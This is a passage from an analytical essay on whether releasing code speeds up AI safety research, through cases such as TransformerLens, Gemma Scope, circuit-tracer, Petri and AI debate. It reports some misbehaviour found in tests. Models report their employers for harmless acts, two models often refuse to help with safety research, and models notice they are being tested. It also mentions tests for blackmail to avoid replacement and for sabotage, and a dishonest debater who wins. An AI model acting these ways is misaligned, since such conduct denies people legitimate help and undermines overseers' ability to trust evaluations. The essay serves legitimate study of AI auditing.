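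NSABB also listed four features that might justify restricting a flu paper: it could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, defences are inadequate, and someone could misuse the paper with little further information or skill. An ordinary alignment method rarely has all four. It may speed up AI development slightly, but the harm is usually indirect and some way off. A program that reliably removed the safeguards from widely used models would come much closer to having all four, especially if the researcher published it as finished code.

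A more basic obstacle for zero-knowledge proofs is that they need a statement a program can check. A program can check that a circuit adds points correctly using at most 1,175 qubits, but not that a training method makes models honest. A researcher could prove that a secret method reaches a certain score on a public test of honesty. Readers would still have to decide whether the test measures honesty, and without the method they would have little chance of finding out how a model might pass it dishonestly. The technique suits capability results better than safety results because improvements in mathematics or programming are much easier to state in checkable form.

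Most training methods would also require too much computation to prove. Google's test simulated about 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion in all, and proving even that took substantial computing power. The reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT used about 30 billion times as many arithmetic operations. A researcher could avoid this computation by proving only how the finished model performed, but then the proof would not show that her method was responsible for the performance.

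Even a proof that was reliable and easy to produce would help the wrong readers. A company with good engineers most needs assurance that the effort will be worthwhile, which DeepMind and Google lacked before GPT-3, and the proof would provide it. A small safety group would still lack the method.

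## What released code did for interpretability and auditing research

Small safety groups lose time when they can't get code, but reproduction tests and hypothetical numbers give only a rough idea of how much. Four tools for examining AI models give more direct evidence. In each case, researchers at an AI company described the technique publicly before anyone released a version that outsiders could run.

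| Tool | What it does | First described | Runnable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reads and changes the activity inside a model | December 2021, as Anthropic's Garçon | August 2022 |
| Gemma Scope | Splits that activity into features a person can interpret | 2023, in papers on sparse autoencoders | July 2024 |
| circuit-tracer | Maps how features lead to an answer | March 2025 | May 2025 |
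| Petri | Tests a model's behaviour in simulated situations | July 2025, as Anthropic's red-teaming agent | October 2025 |

### A thousand lines of code at Anthropic

Anyone looking for induction heads has to record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its parts, and sometimes change them to see what happens. Anthropic's researchers did nearly all such work with a tool called Garçon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained the tool's design with short code samples, but Anthropic did not release the program. It was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied on Anthropic's own software for running a model across many chips. The post invited people at other laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar.

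Neel Nanda then left Anthropic, tried to do independent research and became "extremely frustrated" with the public tools. He wrote TransformerLens, whose documentation credits Garçon's interface as a major inspiration. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project to August 2022, eight months after the Garçon post. Nanda already knew Garçon from working at Anthropic, so someone with only the post might have needed much longer.

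Without such a library, researchers wrote their own "hooks", small functions that run at a chosen point inside the network. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows an experiment that changes three neurons in six lines with hooks and in three with the paper's own library, NNsight. That saves very little work on one experiment, but researchers who compare several models have to keep rewriting their hooks because, as *nnterp* (2025) points out, model families name and arrange their parts differently. TransformerLens now handles more than 9,000 open models from over 50 families.

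The library's documentation lists eight studies that used it, including a method for finding circuits automatically and an analysis of a model that plays the board game Othello. Connor Kissane also used it to partially replicate Anthropic's induction heads study, whose models and training code Anthropic had not released. Nanda co-wrote five of the eight studies, so the list partly reflects his productivity and mentoring. The library might have spread much less if he had published it and moved on.

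Even with free code, most researchers did not use the strongest open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They partly blame engineering difficulties, since a model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of GPU memory before an experiment starts. Their solution lets researchers send experiments to shared servers where a large model is already running. But some researchers may have preferred small models. Nanda tells newcomers that many important problems need nothing bigger.

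### Gemma Scope and the price of training

Activations are hard to read because each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite them as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally has a meaning of its own. It learns two steps:

feature strengths = σ(W₁ × activations + b₁)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × feature strengths + b₂

Training sets W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. In the version Google DeepMind used, σ sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

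loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × number of active features

With an illustrative λ of 0.1, a description that uses 50 features and has an error of 10 has a loss of 15 (10 + 0.1 × 50). One that uses 80 features and has an error of 8 has a loss of 16 (8 + 0.1 × 80), so training pushes toward the shorter description even though it is less accurate.

Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere had already published the full method for training sparse autoencoders, but outsiders lacked trained ones. Most work on modern models covered one layer, and much of it used private models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced more than 400 autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Tom Lieberum, first author of the accompanying paper, had as a student used Anthropic's written definition to find likely induction heads in GPT-2.

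No student would have had the computing resources to rebuild Gemma Scope from a definition alone. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports using more than 20% of the computing power that trained GPT-3. A fifth of Meta's computing bill for replicating GPT-3 would be about $1.2 million, though chips had become cheaper by 2024. Even for one autoencoder, the training data from a single location in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the training program had to read more than a gibibyte of it every second.

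Researchers studying one layer of a small model did not need the whole set of autoencoders, because they could train their own, as several academic groups had done. The release mattered most for research on how layers work together, which few people outside a large company could otherwise have done.

DeepMind is the main source on what followed the first release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) credits that release with enabling research on hallucinations, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. The company is praising its own product and gives no count of papers. But it did fund a second release, which required storing about 110 petabytes of data. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they made it in response to a surge of work with such autoencoders and were encouraged by the quality of outside research using the first set.

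### Tracing a circuit without building the tracer

An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing tries to show this with an attribution graph. It uses transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what a layer does to its input. If the researcher also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct links between features become simple multiplication:

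contribution of A to B = strength of A × weight of the link from A to B

If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a "Dallas" feature feeding a "Texas" feature, which feeds "Austin". If "Texas" has a strength of 4 and its link to "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to "Austin".

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) came out about two months after the papers on the method. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work on the library with Decode Research. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) explains that the tools for finding, displaying and checking circuits had been complex and spread across several libraries. The new library combines these steps and has run on models with up to 14 billion parameters. People can also explore the circuit graphs on the Neuronpedia website.

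McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind credit Anthropic's papers with showing the value of transcoders that span several layers, and they trained their own for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Academics without DeepMind's engineers and chips can now use Anthropic's library with DeepMind's trained transcoders.

### Petri at a government institute

Petri automates tests of how a model behaves. To find out whether a model would, say, blackmail someone to avoid replacement, researchers used to invent a company, write its emails, build the tools the model would use, run the test and read the transcripts. With Petri, a researcher describes the situation in a few sentences. An AI model called the auditor then plays the users and simulates the tools, and it can go back and try another approach if the model it is testing refuses. A third model scores the conversation for deception and other behaviour.

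Anthropic had described an earlier version of Petri that summer, after using it to examine Claude 4. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. Outsiders received the prompts but had to write the program to run them. In October, Anthropic released Petri with 111 ready-made scenarios and results for 14 leading models. In some tests, models tried to report their employer for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy.

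The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri before its release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute built on Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, though two models often refused to help. It also found that the open-source Petri could be unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses, which might let a model recognise that it was being tested. The institute therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to its model, and built an imitation on top of Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions and judged the institute's less test-like 74% of the time.

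Anthropic then learned from its users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adopts the institute's distinction between signs of testing that come from the task itself, which testers often can't avoid, and those that come from a badly simulated environment. Its changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. An add-on to the third version runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian's *Inspect Petri* now lists an AISI team as a development partner.

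Researchers elsewhere have taken Petri apart for their own purposes:

- *AuditBench* (2026) gives its investigating agents 50 Petri conversations to read as evidence.
- *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) measures the effects of training with 101 of Petri's scenarios and eight of its 38 scoring scales.
- *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses Petri to look for unwanted traits outside the subject a model was trained on.
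- *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removes the auditor's ability to go back, which makes the results easier to measure.

These changes are much easier to make to a program than to a description. They also mean that Petri scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which calls Petri a leading tool, finds that the results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

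### AI safety via debate, an idea that waited

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. For example, if one system recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time, the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then needs to check only that point, not every fact about both destinations.

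The paper supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check the answer to any problem in a class called NP if someone supplies a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes working out who wins certain complicated games. People are not perfect judges, so the theorem is little evidence of whether they would pick the honest side.

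In the first, small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. OpenAI also built a website where anyone could try the idea by playing a similar game with pictures, though people could not yet try it on the questions that mattered.

Over the next few years, researchers mostly used people as debaters. In 2020, OpenAI staff reported that a dishonest debater could win with a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate. In 2022, a group at New York University found that short written arguments for opposing answers did not help readers with hard questions about a text. But in a November 2023 study at the same university, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after hearing from only one side.

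Around then, capable language models began to replace human debaters. In the best-known experiment, from February 2024, Akbir Khan and co-workers had models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. DeepMind's tests that July were less encouraging, as debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked but had mixed results on other tasks.

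Almost six years passed between the debate proposal and strong results with language models. Missing code accounts for little of this delay, because a basic debate needs only a few prompts and a loop that passes each argument to the other side. Weak models were a bigger cause. Christiano said that debate had needed far larger models than he expected, and the tests with language models came within about a year of GPT-4's release. A shortage of interested researchers probably added to the delay too, since only a few groups ran experiments with human debaters, which needed no AI. An impressive demonstration might have attracted more researchers.

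### Whether releasing code causes more use

TransformerLens and Petri have had more effect than code releases usually do. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) studied papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and counted how often their code repositories credited earlier ones. The most-credited fifth of repositories received 81.5% of the credits, so most released code got little reuse.

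They also found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average, but they call this a correlation. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently came with code. Well-known teams with strong results may release more code and attract more citations anyway. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022), Raff returned to the papers he had tried to reproduce. Papers with code had more citations, as did those whose results he had reproduced, which is consistent with good work attracting citations for several reasons.

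Differences in age can reverse the citation comparison between papers with and without code. In *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026), papers with open code had a median of 3 citations and the rest had 5, because the papers with code were newer and had less time to be cited.

Better comparisons find that releasing code has a smaller effect on citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) cites a study that matched similar papers and found about 20% more citations after a code repository was created. But the BRACIS paper's own data, from a Brazilian AI conference, shows no robust advantage once a few very popular papers are removed. Matching also can't account for differences that nobody measured, such as how exciting a result is. And citations are a poor measure of whether safety researchers adopt a tool, because they can cite it without using it.

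*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) provides stronger evidence of cause, but it studies the release of model weights rather than code. It compares how language-model researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, changed after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023 with the change in a comparison group. The release added about 0.8 contributions a week per researcher. The estimate was almost the same for academics and people in industry (both about 0.80), so the study doesn't support the idea that a public release helps academics more than companies. However, the margins of error are wide enough to hide a large difference, and the study can't count the work companies do in private, which is much of their work.

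An AI company could run a cleaner test with its own tools. It could prepare ten tools for release, publish five chosen at random immediately and the rest six months later, and count how many outside groups had used each tool by the time of the second release.

### Use by people building stronger models

There is little public evidence that capability teams used these four tools. Elhage and colleagues mention that other teams at Anthropic used Garçon to explore models, but they don't say for what purpose. That use began before any public release, so it didn't depend on one. None of the eight studies in the TransformerLens documentation was an attempt to build a stronger model. However, researchers can now use the library to study Mamba, an architecture that interpretability helped inspire.

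Companies rarely disclose which tools they use in development, so this silence is weak evidence. A better reason to expect little effect is that large companies already have their own versions. Anthropic used Garçon and a predecessor of Petri internally before outsiders had anything similar. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Such assessments help a company decide whether a model is fit to release, which helps its business but doesn't make the model more capable.

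Debate may be a better example of safety research being used to improve capabilities, although it spread as an idea rather than as code. In May 2023, researchers at MIT and Google showed that several copies of a model gave more accurate answers after criticising one another's answers. It is unclear how much this work drew on the 2018 proposal, since asking for a second opinion is a common idea. Still, debate was used to improve language models' performance before the main tests of it as a safety method for them.

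### What coding agents change

An AI agent could probably write something like Garçon's 1,000 lines of code today, at least for a model that fits on one machine. Agents can also build tests. In a 2025 Anthropic study, an agent designed, programmed and ran evaluations by itself, and 88% of its attempts correctly distinguished a model with a planted behaviour from one without. A small group that receives only a description is therefore better able to write its own code than Nanda was in 2022.

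Coding agents work better with existing code. In the RECLAIM experiments, agents reproduced far more results when the papers came with code. Orchestra-Research's *transformer-lens-interpretability* gives coding agents instructions for using TransformerLens. Agents make a released library more valuable to beginners, who can now ask for an experiment in plain English.

Checking interpretability code is also harder than writing it, because a hook that reads the wrong activation still produces a graph. Even correct tools can give different results. Older versions of TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights by default, so their internal readings differed from those of the original model. Many people have used and corrected the shared library, so its errors are more likely to have been found than those in a private copy written overnight, which may have had only one user.

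AI agents don't reduce the cost of producing Gemma Scope. They also can't create the agreement among laboratories, academics and a government institute that makes a shared test such as Petri useful.

Hicsonmez and colleagues nevertheless see code sharing in decline. The proportion of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025. They argue that withholding code to slow competitors gains a company only a little time if the paper is detailed enough for others to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. But a paper can also have enough detail for DeepMind to rebuild the method and too little for a doctoral student to do so.
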